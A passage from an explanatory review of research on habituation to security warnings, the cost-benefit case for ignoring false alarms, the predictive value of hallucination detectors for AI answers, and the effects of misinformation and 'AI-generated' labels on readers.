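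Changing a warning's appearance slowed the decline but didn't stop it. Within a day, fixations fell by about 0.2 per showing for these polymorphic warnings and 0.3 for fixed ones. Over the whole week, the decline per showing was only about a fifth slower for polymorphic warnings than for fixed ones. Polymorphic warnings also didn't improve overnight recovery, although the researchers had expected them to.

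The setting was highly artificial, because participants saw 160 warnings a day while lying in a scanner and had nothing at stake. Vance and colleagues reasonably argue that such heavy repetition makes the test of polymorphic warnings more demanding. But the experiment can't show whether people who look at warnings less also behave less safely.

Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues (2020) examined fatigue more closely in *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects*. They showed 22 people the same warnings and software screenshots six times each, mixed with screenshots that appeared only once. The brain's response to the repeated images was still falling at the sixth showing. In nearly every brain region they examined, a new screenshot drew a stronger response than the last showing of a repeated image, so tiredness can't explain most of the decline.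 Activity rose with repetition in a brain network associated with mind wandering.

Warnings drew a stronger response than ordinary software in some brain regions, including one linked to fear, but that response also faded with repetition. A more alarming warning may therefore attract more attention at first without holding it longer.

### Three weeks in an app store

For their second experiment, Vance and colleagues built an app store for Android phones and told students that it had no connection with the research team. Each weekday for three weeks, the store offered ten little-known apps from a new category. The students had to install three and rank them. Before each installation, a warning listed the permissions the app requested.

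The instructions prohibited four permissions: charging purchases to the user's credit card, deleting photos, recording from the microphone at any time, and selling browsing data. The students passed a quiz on this list before they started. The instructions also said that students might lose their course credit if they reviewed too many dangerous apps.

The analysis covers the 102 students who took part on at least seven days. They saw 7,248 warnings, an average of 4.74 per student each weekday, and 2,695 of those warnings listed a prohibited permission. For 55 students, the warning always looked the same. For the other 47, it changed among 16 variations, half of them animated, and the store switched each student to a different set of four every four days. Adherence fell from 87% to 55% among students who saw the unchanging warning, and from 87% to 76% among those who saw the changing one.

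The quiz makes these results better evidence about attention than most field data. Someone who clicks through a browser warning may disagree with it. These students knew which permissions to reject, and they still objected to them at the end, rating their concern at 6.03 out of 7, compared with 1.97 for the harmless permissions. A student who installed an app that could delete their photos had probably not taken in the list of permissions.

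Part of the decline may have other causes. No risky app harmed a student, so some students may have stopped believing in the danger. Students who rejected an app also had to choose another to make up the three, which may have seemed less worthwhile by the third week. Vance and colleagues reply to the first point that both groups had equally harmless experiences, yet adherence stayed much higher with the changing design. This is a good argument about the 21-point difference between the groups, since only the warning's appearance differed, but it doesn't explain the 11-point fall among students who saw the changing design. That fall could come from habituation, disbelief or boredom with the task.

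### A curve for adherence

The researchers also estimated how much each additional warning reduced adherence. Their model works with odds. If people heed a warning with probability *p*, the odds of heeding it are *p* divided by 1 − *p*, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number. For the fixed design, the main part of the model is:

log-odds of adherence = 2.082 − 0.027 × number of warnings seen

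Predicted adherence starts at 89%, or odds of about 8 to 1, and each warning lowers the odds by about 2.7%. The average student saw 71 warnings over 15 weekdays, at which point predicted adherence is 54%, compared with an observed 55%. Predicted adherence reaches 50% at about 77 warnings.

For the changing design, the model starts slightly higher, at 2.320, and declines by only 0.012 per warning.

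| Warnings seen | Predicted adherence, fixed design | Predicted adherence, changing design |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89% | 91% |
| 25 | 80% | 88% |
| 50 | 68% | 85% |
| 71 | 54% | 81% |

The last figure for the changing design is too high, since the students reached 76%. The equation above also leaves out the effect of rest. When a risky warning came after a break of at least a day, the model adds 0.787 to the log-odds, which would raise adherence at 71 warnings from 54% to 72%. That estimate is shaky because it is statistically significant only in a test for an effect in one direction.

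A chatbot user who gets ten answers a day, each with a disclaimer, would see 77 disclaimers by the eighth day, and one who gets three a day would see that many in less than four weeks. Chrome's certificate warnings came up much less often. At one a month, a user would need more than six years to see 77.

This comparison illustrates how fast exposures build up, but it doesn't predict how many chatbot users will ignore a disclaimer after a week. The students had to respond to each warning before installing the app. The list of permissions changed from app to app, more than a third of the warnings called for a refusal, and the students knew exactly what to refuse. A disclaimer requires no response and its text never changes, so people might stop noticing it much sooner. Many may never have read it, so the curve could start far below 89%. None of these experiments involved AI output.

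Habituation to a general disclaimer may also matter less than habituation to a list of app permissions. The list gives new information about each app, while the disclaimer is only a reminder to chatbot users who have already understood it.

### Habituation to one message can spread to another

A disclaimer that people have stopped noticing could do more harm if they also stopped noticing other messages that look like it. Psychologists call this spread to similar messages generalisation. The browser users in the previous section who mistook a phishing warning for a familiar certificate warning may have been an example, but that study wasn't designed to test for generalisation.

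In an experiment reported in *The Fog of Warnings*, Vance, Eargle and colleagues (2019) paid 600 people online to sort pictures of Batman into cartoons and photographs. After each picture, a small notification reported the participant's score, and the participant had to click "continue". Half of the participants saw a different message instead after the first picture, before they had seen any notifications, and the other half saw it after the fifteenth, when they had dismissed 14.

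The message was one of four imitation Firefox warnings or a picture of a yellow duck. Two of the warnings, requests for the user's location and to install a browser extension, looked much like the score notification. The other two, about saving a program and opening a spreadsheet with macros, looked quite different.

Fourteen routine clicks made people considerably more likely to accept the requests that looked like the notification. By the reported odds, acceptance of the location request rose from about 25% to 46%, and acceptance of the extension request from about 25% to 39%. Participants also moved the mouse faster. Acceptance of the two warnings that looked different did not change significantly. People who saw the duck reacted about as quickly late in the task as early on, which suggests they weren't just tired.

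The evidence that habituation spreads is stronger than the evidence that a distinct appearance prevents it. Only about 3% of people accepted the message about saving a program at either point, so the experiment could easily have missed a doubling of that rate. Participants also responded to that message faster after the 14 notifications. The four warnings differed in what they asked about as well as in how they looked. Vance and colleagues acknowledge that practice at the task, or absorption in it, might explain some of the faster responses.

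A later article with the same main title, *The Fog of Warnings* (2025), reports two field experiments and a brain-scanning experiment on the same problem. It concludes that designers can reduce the spread of habituation from ordinary notifications to security warnings by making the warnings look different or having people respond to them in a different way. It also notes that habituation can spread even when people can consciously tell the two apart.

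If this holds for AI products, a targeted flag should not resemble the general disclaimer. Suppose the chatbot in the ibuprofen example detects that the parent mentioned infant drops and adds a line about their strength, in the same grey type and position as the usual notice. The parent has never seen this warning, but may have learned from hundreds of earlier notices to skip text that looks like it.

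### Does changing the appearance keep working?

A redesign draws attention partly because it is new. *Your Attention Please* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2013) describes an earlier experiment by Kim and Wogalter in which people became more alert when a familiar warning was redesigned. Their habituation returned when the old design was restored. Polymorphic warnings, which change their appearance repeatedly, are designed to keep renewing that alertness.

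Varying a warning's appearance works for at least a few weeks. In the scanner, participants saw each of the four variations about a hundred times over five days, and the changing warnings still held attention better than the fixed ones. *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs* (Vance, Kirwan and colleagues, 2017), an earlier report of that experiment, concludes that designers can reuse a small set of variations instead of making a new one for every showing. But the small set was tested only on attention. Adherence improved in the app store, but the store kept supplying new variations, so that result doesn't show that four would be enough to change behaviour for three weeks.

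They also don't show what happens after the third week. Adherence with the changing design was still falling then, and if it kept following the fitted curve, it would reach 50% after about 170 to 190 warnings. A chatbot user who gets ten answers a day, each with a warning, would see that many in less than three weeks.

The evidence that changing a warning's appearance affects decisions as well as eye movements is also limited, and comes mainly from the app-store experiment with 102 students. In an earlier laboratory study by Brustoloni and Villamarín-Salomón, people ignored a security message less often in risky situations when its buttons changed position at random. They may have paid more attention to the message, but moving the buttons also disrupts the habit of clicking in a particular spot.

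Vance and colleagues worried that people might come to dislike the constant changes. Every student in the group with changing warnings noticed the changes, but this group still heeded more warnings than the other. However, the published results cover adherence and not annoyance, and the students were paid to keep using the store, whereas ordinary users could switch to another product. Animation also caused a problem in the scanner, because participants couldn't fix their eyes on a warning while it was moving.

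Changing a warning's appearance could also make a genuine one harder to recognise. People learn what the real warning looks like when its design is fixed, but if they expect it to vary, they have less reason to suspect a fake. These experiments didn't test this effect. One compromise would be to keep a few features constant, such as the position and the signal word, and vary the rest. For AI output, the risk of fakes is probably greatest where a chatbot displays text from web pages or emails, since an attacker might include text that looks like a system message.

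### Making people handle the important words

Bravo-Lillo and colleagues tested "attractors", which are changes to a dialog box that draw the user's attention to the one piece of text that should decide their choice. Some only highlighted the text. Others kept the risky button disabled until the user had waited for an animation, moved the mouse across the key words, or typed them out. These steps appeared only when the user moved towards the risky button, so anyone who chose the safe option could leave at once.

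In the first experiment, people who thought they were reviewing online games saw a dialog box asking to install software from "Miicr0s0ft". In the second, a game asked for access to all files on the computer. The researchers' preferred attractors cut the share of people who took the less safe option by up to half, although the second experiment was too small to confirm the effect.

Their third experiment was about habituation. Participants dismissed the same box many times while the highlighted text contained nothing useful, and then the text changed to something they needed to read. People whose box had one of the preferred attractors were two to three times as likely to notice the change the first time it appeared. But everyone had seen many repetitions before the change, so the experiment couldn't measure how much the repetition had reduced their attention.

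A year later, the same team added groups who had seen the box only a few times (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2014, *Harder to Ignore?*). Without an attractor, the share of people who responded to the change was about a third as large after heavy repetition as after light repetition. Some attractors also lost their effect with repetition. The two that forced people to interact with the changing text were the only designs in this research whose effect didn't measurably decline as exposure increased.

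This result helps explain why an extra click did so little in Chrome's tests. People can click twice without reading anything, but it is hard to retype a company's name without seeing its spelling.

Retyping takes extra effort. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues expected people to find it "quite annoying" and suggested keeping it for cases where a mistake would be particularly serious. The test also covered only one session, so people might still learn over several months to retype words without thinking about them.

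The method also needs text worth reading. Making people type "ChatGPT can make mistakes" would direct their attention to a sentence they already know. In the ibuprofen example, the chatbot could more usefully ask the parent for the number of milligrams per millilitre on the bottle before giving a dose. The parent would then have to check the concentration, which determines whether 5 millilitres is safe, and the chatbot would have the information it needed to answer correctly.

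### Showing fewer warnings

These remedies are meant to restore attention after repetition has reduced it. Designers can also repeat the warning less often. Bolkan (2018), in *Research*, quotes Anthony Vance advising designers to be "as judicious as possible" with the number of warnings before adding visual novelty. The 2017 report on the scanner experiment likewise recommends removing routine alerts and saving polymorphic designs for important messages.

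The fitted curve gives a rough estimate of how much this could help. The average student saw 71 warnings, but only about 26 listed a prohibited permission. If the store had shown only those 26, the curve for the fixed design would predict adherence of about 80% at the end of the three weeks, slightly above the 76% that students achieved with the changing design and all 71 warnings.

This calculation assumes that the number of warnings caused the decline. The students saw more warnings as the days went by, so boredom with the task over the three weeks may have caused some of the decline, and fewer warnings wouldn't have prevented that. On the other hand, the students would probably have had more reason to read each warning if every one had listed something dangerous, and the calculation ignores that benefit.

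Another way to reduce repetition is to save the user's last decision. Weinberger and Felt (2016), in *A Week to Remember*, studied how long Chrome should save a decision to proceed past a certificate warning. If the warning appears on every visit, users have to answer the same question again, but a single mistake becomes permanent if it never reappears. The researchers compared six policies in a field experiment lasting several months, and Chrome adopted a policy of saving decisions for one week.

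Engineers can make some warnings unnecessary by removing the danger. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues give the example of running untrusted code in a sandbox, a closed-off environment where it can do little damage, so users don't have to decide whether to trust it. Similarly, an AI company can let an agent work on a copy of the user's files.

It is harder to decide which warnings to drop from a chatbot's answers. The app store could have left out the harmless permission lists without loss, because the researchers had decided in advance which permissions were dangerous. A company that wanted to warn users only about its chatbot's wrong answers would need a way to identify them.

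## When is it reasonable to ignore a warning?

Ignoring a warning is reasonable when the effort of following it outweighs the harm it prevents. In *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009), the Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley applied this test to the security advice of his day and concluded that users were mostly right to reject it. He thought that security experts, who tended to blame laziness or ignorance, had counted the benefits of their advice but not the time users would spend following it.

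### Herley's argument

His clearest example is phishing. He put the share of users who fell victim each year at 0.37% and assumed that each victim spent ten hours sorting out the damage. Spread over all users, that is 2.2 minutes per person per year. Someone who spends a minute a day inspecting web addresses for signs of fraud gives up 365 minutes a year, or 164 times as much. Even advice that prevented every phishing attack would be worth only 0.36 seconds a day. (Herley gives this limit for advice that halves the risk, but in that case it should be 0.18 seconds.)

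If advice lowers the yearly chance of a harm by Δp, and the harm costs H, following the advice is worthwhile only when its yearly cost is less than Δp × H. Experts often justify their advice by the worst case, H, but the harm from phishing averaged over everyone was about 270 times smaller. Banks also refunded most stolen money, so a typical user's direct loss was close to zero.

Herley admitted that nobody knew how often most attacks succeeded. His argument is strongest against advice that people have to follow every day. A browser's phishing warning appears only occasionally, takes a few seconds to obey and is nearly always right, so by his reasoning it is easily worth the effort. The case for obeying certificate warnings is much weaker.

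### Warnings about wrong clocks

Herley knew of no evidence of "a single user being saved from harm by a certificate error". Phishing sites seldom used certificates, and the few that did used valid ones, so he treated practically all certificate warnings as false alarms. That goes a little too far, because the warnings may have prevented attacks that never appeared in the data. Attackers avoided faulty certificates because browsers would have warned about them. But an individual user gets that protection even if they ignore every warning, as long as enough other people heed theirs.

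Acer, Stark and colleagues (2017) investigated the causes of certificate warnings in *Where the Wild Warnings Are*. Over one year, Chrome users who had volunteered to share data sent Google 361 million reports of certificate errors. The researchers' software found a cause for 63% of them. About half of the explained errors came from badly configured websites, and the other half from the user's device or network. On Windows, a third of all reports came from computers whose clocks were wrong, which can make a valid certificate look out of date. On Android, 36% came from sites that didn't send all the certificates the phone needed. The researchers also examined 100 of the unexplained reports by hand and found that ordinary faults had caused 88 of them.

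These reports can't rule out attacks, because an attacker who controls the connection can also block the report. But they do show that users had good reason to assume a certificate warning was caused by somebody's mistake.

Acer and colleagues responded by removing false warnings. When Chrome recognised that the device's clock was wrong, it showed a page explaining the problem, and users corrected the clock in 53% of cases, compared with 3.9% when they saw the general certificate warning. Chrome also began fetching missing certificates on Android, which cut their share of certificate errors there from 36% to 3%. The researchers expected four such changes to replace about a quarter of all certificate warnings.

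### How people treat unreliable alarms

In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted them with alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About 90% responded to roughly the share of alarms they expected to be true, a pattern called probability matching. The others responded to nearly all or nearly none.

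Probability matching, which means responding to alarms about as often as they are true, is a poor strategy for someone who can't tell true alarms from false ones. If 30% of alarms are true, responding to a random 30% is the right decision 58% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7), while ignoring them all is right 70% of the time. That comparison treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad. If missing a danger is much worse than responding to a false alarm, as with a fire, people may do best to respond every time.

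In *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) ran four experiments in which 256 people worked in a simulated chemical plant. An alarm system caught 80% of the faulty containers and wrongly flagged 40% of the good ones. The researchers varied only the base rate, the share of containers that were faulty, so the share of alarms that were correct ranged from 10% to 90%.

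In the first experiment, people had no way to check an alarm. By the second half, they responded to almost every alarm when at least 70% were true, but to only about 16% of alarms when 10% were true. Of the 35 people whose alarms were true half the time or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of their alarms.

The second experiment added a check that took about eight seconds and always gave the right answer. People then ignored very few alarms, even when 90% were false. Checking reduced their output in the other task, where the groups with less reliable alarms completed about 61 orders on average, compared with 75 in the first experiment. Nearly doubling the time needed for a check made little difference, but when a third task was added, people whose alarms were 90% false went back to ignoring most of them.

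A quick, dependable check can therefore keep people responding to an alarm they know is unreliable, unless they are very busy. Checking an AI answer is often neither quick nor dependable, as with the parent who found the wrong dosing chart.

### The same detector on a better model

The share of warnings that are true is called the positive predictive value. It depends on the base rate as well as on the detector, as the chemical plant shows, so an error detector for AI answers can get less useful when the AI improves.

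Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers and 5% are wrong. A detector catches 80% of the errors and wrongly flags 10% of the good answers. It raises 40 true flags and 95 false ones, so about 30% are true. The company then releases a model that gets only 1% wrong. The same detector now raises 8 true flags and 99 false ones, so about 7.5% are true. Users still see 107 flags, down from 135, but each is only about a quarter as likely to be right.

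The general formula is:

positive predictive value = (h × b) / (h × b + f × (1 − b))

Here b is the base rate of wrong answers, h is the share of wrong answers that the detector catches, and f is the share of good answers that it flags. For a general disclaimer, h and f are both 1, so the formula reduces to b. The disclaimer is therefore right 5% of the time with the first model and 1% with the second.

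When errors are rare, reducing false flags makes warnings far more reliable than catching more errors does. On the better model, if a detector caught every error but still flagged 10% of good answers, 9% of its warnings would be correct. If it still caught 80% of errors but flagged only 1% of good answers, 45% of its warnings would be correct.

### When checking pays

Whether a 7.5% chance of an error justifies a check depends on what the check costs and what it could save. Checking pays when

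p × d × L > c

where p is the chance that the flagged answer is wrong, d is the chance that checking finds the error, L is the loss from using a wrong answer, and c is the cost of checking. If a check takes 2 minutes and finds 80% of errors, and a wrong answer wastes 30 minutes, the break-even p is 2 / (0.8 × 30), or about 8%.

| Per 1,000 answers | 5% wrong | 1% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| True flags | 40 | 8 |
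| False flags | 95 | 99 |
| Share of flags that are true | 30% | 7.5% |
| Time spent checking every flag | 270 minutes | 214 minutes |
| Time saved by checking | 960 minutes | 192 minutes |

The flags are worth checking on the older model but not on the better one, though only the model changed. People who ignore every flag on the better model still lose less time. They lose 300 minutes to wrong answers, while people who check every flag on the older model lose 810 minutes, 270 to checking and 540 to errors that get through anyway.

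Obeying a general disclaimer would mean checking all 1,000 answers, which would take 2,000 minutes. Checking them would save 1,200 minutes with the older model and 240 with the better one, so ignoring the disclaimer is reasonable with either model when each error would waste only half an hour.

The same rule gives a different result when the stakes are higher. If 1% of answers are wrong and there is no flag, a two-minute check is worthwhile if the possible loss exceeds 250 minutes, or about four hours. A child's overdose could easily lead to more than four hours in hospital, apart from any other harm, so the parent should check the dose. But the check may well miss the error. If it catches only three errors in ten, the loss has to exceed 11 hours to justify checking. Telling the parent what to look for raises d, the chance that the check catches an error, which can make a warning worth heeding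 even if the detector stays the same.

### Detectors in 2025 and 2026

Published error rates need care in this calculation because some don't measure the share of all responses that are wrong. Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, guesses wrongly on 50 and says it doesn't know on the other 50. Some tests would divide the 50 wrong guesses by the 100 questions the model didn't answer correctly and report a "hallucination rate" of 50%, even though only 5% of all its responses were wrong.

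Figures for detectors can mislead in a similar way, because tests often contain a much higher share of wrong answers than ordinary use. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) describes a detector that flagged 56.9% of wrong answers and 29.7% of right ones. About 85% of its flags were correct, but three quarters of the answers in the test were wrong. If one answer in ten were wrong, the rate reported for GPT-5, only about 18% of its flags would be correct.

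Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *HALLMARK*, provide both the base rate and the detection rates for a narrower task, checking whether the references in scientific papers are genuine. They consider 2% a realistic share of bad citations in conference submissions. In their main test, Claude Opus 4.7 caught 90.6% of bad citations and wrongly flagged 15.4% of good ones. Among 1,000 citations, 20 of them bad, it would raise 18 true flags and 151 false ones, so about 11% of its flags would be true. With the costs assumed above, those flags are barely worth checking. DeepSeek-V3.2 caught 91.1% of bad citations but wrongly flagged 70.2% of good ones. Fewer than 3% of its flags would be true, so an editor could reasonably ignore them.

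The researchers also collected 341 citations that ChatGPT had written, of which 169 were hallucinated. If Claude Opus 4.7 performed equally well on those, about 85% of its flags would be correct, compared with 11% on conference papers.

In *HalluPeer*, Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026) examined 1,161 real, human-written peer reviews and found 20 containing claims that the reviewed paper didn't support. Their detector caught all 20 but also flagged 22.1% of the others, or about 250 reviews, so only about 7% of its flags were correct.

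Engineers can remove the causes of some false flags, as with Chrome's clock errors. *HalluDetect* (2025) reports that two existing detectors caught 97% to 98% of a legal chatbot's hallucinations, but only 28% to 31% of their flags were correct. They often flagged the chatbot's questions and suggestions as false statements. A new detector filtered these out, and about 55% of its flags were correct, although one version caught only 81% of the hallucinations.

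Detectors also miss errors, so an unflagged answer may still be wrong. In *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025), the best of six models missed nearly 30% of the hallucinations in real conversations. The errors that remain as chatbots improve may be harder to catch. Kim and colleagues found that most AI checkers spotted nearly all of the crudest fake citations but had trouble with titles wrong by a word or two. If the remaining errors are harder to catch, the detector in the example would catch less than 80% of the better model's errors, and fewer than 7.5% of its flags would be correct.

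### Where the calculation can mislead users

Rare but very large losses can make more flags worth checking. Suppose one in every 200 correctly flagged errors costs 200 hours and the rest cost 30 minutes. The average loss is then about 90 minutes, and the break-even p falls from 8% to under 3%, so flags that are correct 7.5% of the time become worth checking. But someone who gets ten answers a day from the better model would have a 200-hour loss only about once every seven years, so they could ignore flags for years and wrongly conclude that doing so is safe.

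People can draw the same lesson from a public alarm. The warning siren in the town of Carnation has repeatedly gone off by mistake, and one resident told Nautilus that if it had sounded that day, she would have waited to find out whether it was real. In a real emergency, that delay could do more harm than all the false alarms combined.

Herley believed that users understood their risks better than the experts did. That is plausible for nuisances that people meet often and whose results they can see. Users of AI often don't learn whether a flag on an answer was right. If 30% of a detector's flags are correct, but users discover only a quarter of the errors it correctly flags, it will seem to be right 7.5% of the time. They would then ignore it, even though checking would be worth the effort. Participants in Manzey and colleagues' experiments had much better information, because they practised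 with immediate feedback and then saw the alarm system's actual record.

Even an accurate estimate can go out of date. In Kim and colleagues' test, Claude Opus 4.7 wrongly flagged 7.2% of good citations in May 2026 and 15.4% in September. If 2% of all citations were bad and the model caught the same share of them in both months, the share of its flags that were correct would have fallen from about 20% to 11%, with no obvious sign to users.

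The break-even rule also applies to only one flag at a time, but a habit of ignoring harmless warnings can carry over to warnings about real threats, as the experiments on routine notifications suggest. Acer and colleagues found that governments ran 65 of the 100 websites whose faulty set-up produced the most error reports. They worried that people were learning to click through warnings on the sites where they pay their taxes. Each click may have been reasonable, since the site was probably genuine, but the habit could harm them if someone does intercept the connection.

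The company that shows the warnings can account for the burden of false warnings more easily than the user can. Akhawe and Felt describe two views of false certificate warnings. One is that the warning should turn people away every time, because lost visitors give website owners a reason to fix their certificates. The other is that it should give people enough information to recognise a false alarm and continue. Under either view, Akhawe and Felt wanted browsers to minimise false warnings. A chatbot company could do the same by raising the threshold for flagging an answer as its model improves, while keeping a lower threshold for subjects such as drug doses, where one missed error can do far more harm than many unnecessary checks.

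## What do warnings and labels on online content do to readers?

Readers usually believe a news headline a little less when it has a warning label, and they may believe the unlabeled headlines around it a little more. The second effect matters if a chatbot company raises its threshold for flagging answers. More errors will then appear without a flag, and users may assume that someone has checked the unflagged answers. Studies of browser warnings have rarely looked at how people treat sites that trigger no warning.

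### A blocking page for disinformation

Kaiser, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting Security Warnings to Counter Online Disinformation*, adapted Google's security warnings to warn about disinformation. They asked 40 students to look up four facts through Google, such as the political party of Taiwan's premier. Each fact was available on two websites, and for two of the facts the researchers attached a warning to one of the sites. Half of the students got a passive warning, a line of bold text and a red icon beside the search result. The other half got a blocking page after they clicked the result.

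Students clicked past 33 of the 40 passive warnings but only 18 of the 40 blocking ones. The gap for phishing warnings was in the same direction. Of the 20 students who got the passive warning, 13 didn't realise it was about disinformation. Most of those 13 had seen the icon but not the text. All 20 students who got the blocking page noticed it, but only 12 understood it. Seven thought it was about a virus or some other threat and went back without reading it.

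The researchers then tested eight blocking pages on 238 people recruited online. With a warning, people opened a second source in 86% of searches, compared with 19% without one. The wording made no measurable difference. One page showed a skull and crossbones and said only that the website was dangerous. It got almost the lowest possible score for comprehension, yet liberal participants who saw it opened a second source 85% of the time, compared with 87% for the page they understood best. Kaiser and colleagues suspect that people turned back mainly because continuing was a nuisance.

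The task also made it easy to turn back, because three of the search results contained the answer and only the first of these that a person clicked set off a warning. Someone who gives up on a chatbot's answer, by contrast, has to start a new search. The researchers also recorded which pages people visited but not what they believed afterwards, so we can't tell from the 86% whether the second source corrected anything.

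A few people resisted the warning because of its subject. One student turned back, realised that the warning was about disinformation and not malware, and then tried to reach the site because they disliked being told what they could read.

### Labels on false headlines

Social networks have mostly used passive labels, such as a note under a post that fact-checkers dispute it. In *Misinformation warning labels are widely effective*, Martel and Rand (2023) reviewed the research and concluded that these labels reduce both belief in false posts and their spread, though how much depends on the label and the content. In *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers*, Martel and Rand (2024) combined 21 experiments with 14,133 participants and found that the labels worked even on people who distrusted the fact-checkers.

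In a typical headline experiment, people look at one post at a time and rate it, so they are likely to see the label. Kaiser's students were searching for a fact and often missed the passive warnings. This difference may explain why the results seem to conflict, with passive warnings doing little in the search experiment. The headline experiments are therefore better evidence of what a label does once somebody has read it than of whether people notice it.

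The 21 experiments also put labels on a high proportion of the false posts. Real fact-checkers can't do that, since checking a story takes much longer than inventing one. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues examined what happens to the false stories that fact-checkers miss in *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020).

In their first experiment, 5,271 Americans rated the accuracy of 24 headlines, half of them false. One group saw no labels. The other saw six of the 12 false headlines marked "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers", the wording Facebook had introduced. On a scale from 0 to 1, false headlines scored 0.220 on average in the group without labels. In the other group, false headlines with a label scored 0.187, and those without one scored 0.229. True headlines also scored slightly higher in the group with labels (0.542, against 0.530 without). These effects are small, but the increase for unlabelled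 false headlines was about a third as large as the drop for labelled ones. When the researchers asked some participants what a missing label meant, 21.5% said that fact-checkers had verified the headline.

The effects were larger in a second experiment, which asked 1,568 people which headlines they would consider sharing. This time the researchers stamped "FALSE" in red across three quarters of the false headlines. When no headlines were stamped, people would consider sharing 29.8% of the false ones. When some were stamped, people would consider sharing 16.1% of the stamped headlines and 36.2% of the unstamped false ones.

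The stamps still reduced overall sharing of false headlines, to about 21%, because most of those headlines were stamped. If the two effects had stayed the same size, stamping fewer than about a third of the false headlines would have increased overall sharing of them. In practice, the boost to unstamped headlines would probably shrink as coverage fell, since a missing stamp means less when fact-checkers have checked very little.

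### When a missing label is evidence

People in the second experiment had good reason to trust unstamped headlines more. The researchers had told them that fact-checkers had examined 75% of the headlines, and that unstamped headlines were either true or unchecked. Each person saw 20 unstamped headlines, of which 16 were true, so an unstamped headline had an 80% chance of being true, compared with 50% when nothing was stamped. The extra trust was justified on average, but it also extended to the four unstamped headlines that were false.

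Pennycook and colleagues also showed this mathematically. In their model, a reader who updates beliefs by the rules of probability will trust unlabelled headlines more, whatever the reader already believed. The model also predicts that labelling the true headlines that fact-checkers have verified will remedy this. When the researchers stamped "TRUE" on three quarters of the true headlines, only four true and four false headlines had no stamp, so a missing stamp no longer suggested that a headline was true. The extra trust in unstamped headlines disappeared and even reversed slightly.

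The same reasoning applies to flags on AI answers. In the previous section's symbols (b for the base rate of errors, h for the share of them caught, f for the share of good answers flagged), the formula is:

chance that an unflagged answer is wrong = b × (1 − h) / (b × (1 − h) + (1 − b) × (1 − f))

The older chatbot from that section makes 50 errors in 1,000 answers. The detector catches 80% of them and leaves 865 answers without a flag. Of those, 10 are wrong, or about 1.2%, so a missing flag makes an error less likely. If the detector caught only 20% of the errors, 895 answers would have no flag and 40 of them would be wrong, or about 4.5%, which is hardly better than the 5% error rate with no detector.

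Both of these products leave most answers unflagged, so a user can't easily tell them apart. If a check still takes two minutes but a wrong answer wastes 100 minutes instead of 30, checking is worthwhile when the chance of an error is above 2.5%. Users of the first product can then reasonably stop checking unflagged answers, while users of the second should keep checking every answer. If users of the second product assume the detector is good, the flags will have made them worse off.

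Later research on the effect is mixed. In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, Altay and Gilardi (2024) put a "false" label on every false headline and found no significant change in how people rated the true ones. Labels saying "AI-generated" also had no significant effect on unlabelled headlines. But the experiment had only about 400 people in each group, and Pennycook's team needed thousands to detect a change of about one percentage point. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes a study that did find a spillover. Labelling AI-generated images made people more willing to believe false claims accompanied by human-made images, which had no label.

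### Warnings about distressing content

Trigger warnings tell people that a text or film deals with something distressing, such as sexual violence, so that they can avoid it or prepare themselves. A 2023 meta-analysis by Bridgland, Jones and Bellet found that the warnings made people more anxious beforehand but had no effect on how distressed they were by the material itself or how well they understood it. In most cases the warnings also had no effect on whether people avoided the material, and in some circumstances they made people more likely to choose it.

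Bridgland, Bellet and Takarangi studied the warning screens that Instagram uses to blur sensitive photographs, and found that most people chose to uncover the image. The screens didn't deter psychologically vulnerable people, whom they were partly meant to protect.

Most people went past these screens, whereas most turned back at Kaiser's pages, which also blocked the content. The most likely reason is that Kaiser's searchers could get what they wanted elsewhere. Someone curious about a blurred photograph has to look at it to find out what it shows, and has just learned from the notice that it is unusual. Users may also go past a warning that covers an AI product's answer, because they asked for that answer and have no substitute on the screen.

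The screens may still be useful even though most people remove them, because they give people a choice and a minority leave the picture covered. But they can't do much to reduce how many people see the picture, and the evidence on trigger warnings gives little reason to think that those who look will be less upset.

### Labels that say AI made it

Readers often treat a label such as "AI-generated" as a mild warning, even though it only describes where the content came from. The label is evidence of an error only if AI content in that setting is wrong more often than other content.

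In the first of Altay and Gilardi's experiments, people saw 16 headlines, half true and half false. ChatGPT had written half of each kind, so authorship gave no clue to whether a headline was true. The "AI-generated" label still lowered ratings by 2.66 percentage points, compared with 9.33 for a "false" label. The AI label affected true and false headlines about equally and had a similar effect on headlines written by humans. Without labels, people rated ChatGPT's headlines as more accurate than the human ones.

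A second experiment suggests why. Some participants learned that "AI-generated" meant only that AI had polished a journalist's text, and for them the label had no significant effect. Others learned that AI had chosen the topic and written the whole article, and they reacted much like people who got no explanation. Altay and Gilardi conclude that readers assume full automation unless told otherwise.

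Labels with stronger wording have a stronger effect. Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, showed 7,579 Americans social media posts with misleading AI-generated images. In their first experiment, an "AI-generated" label reduced belief in a post's claim by 0.14 standard deviations, and a "manipulated" label reduced it by 0.27. Only the "manipulated" label significantly affected whether people said they would share the post. Because every image in these experiments was misleading, any drop in belief looks like an improvement, and the results can't show how much the same labels would reduce belief in a post with an honest illustration.

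Sometimes readers believe a label but respond to the content much as they would have without it. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), participants read messages about public policies that were labelled as written by AI, labelled as written by a human, or not labelled. Of the people who saw a label, 94.6% believed it. The labels had no significant effect on how much the messages changed participants' views, how accurate participants thought the messages were, or whether they meant to share them.

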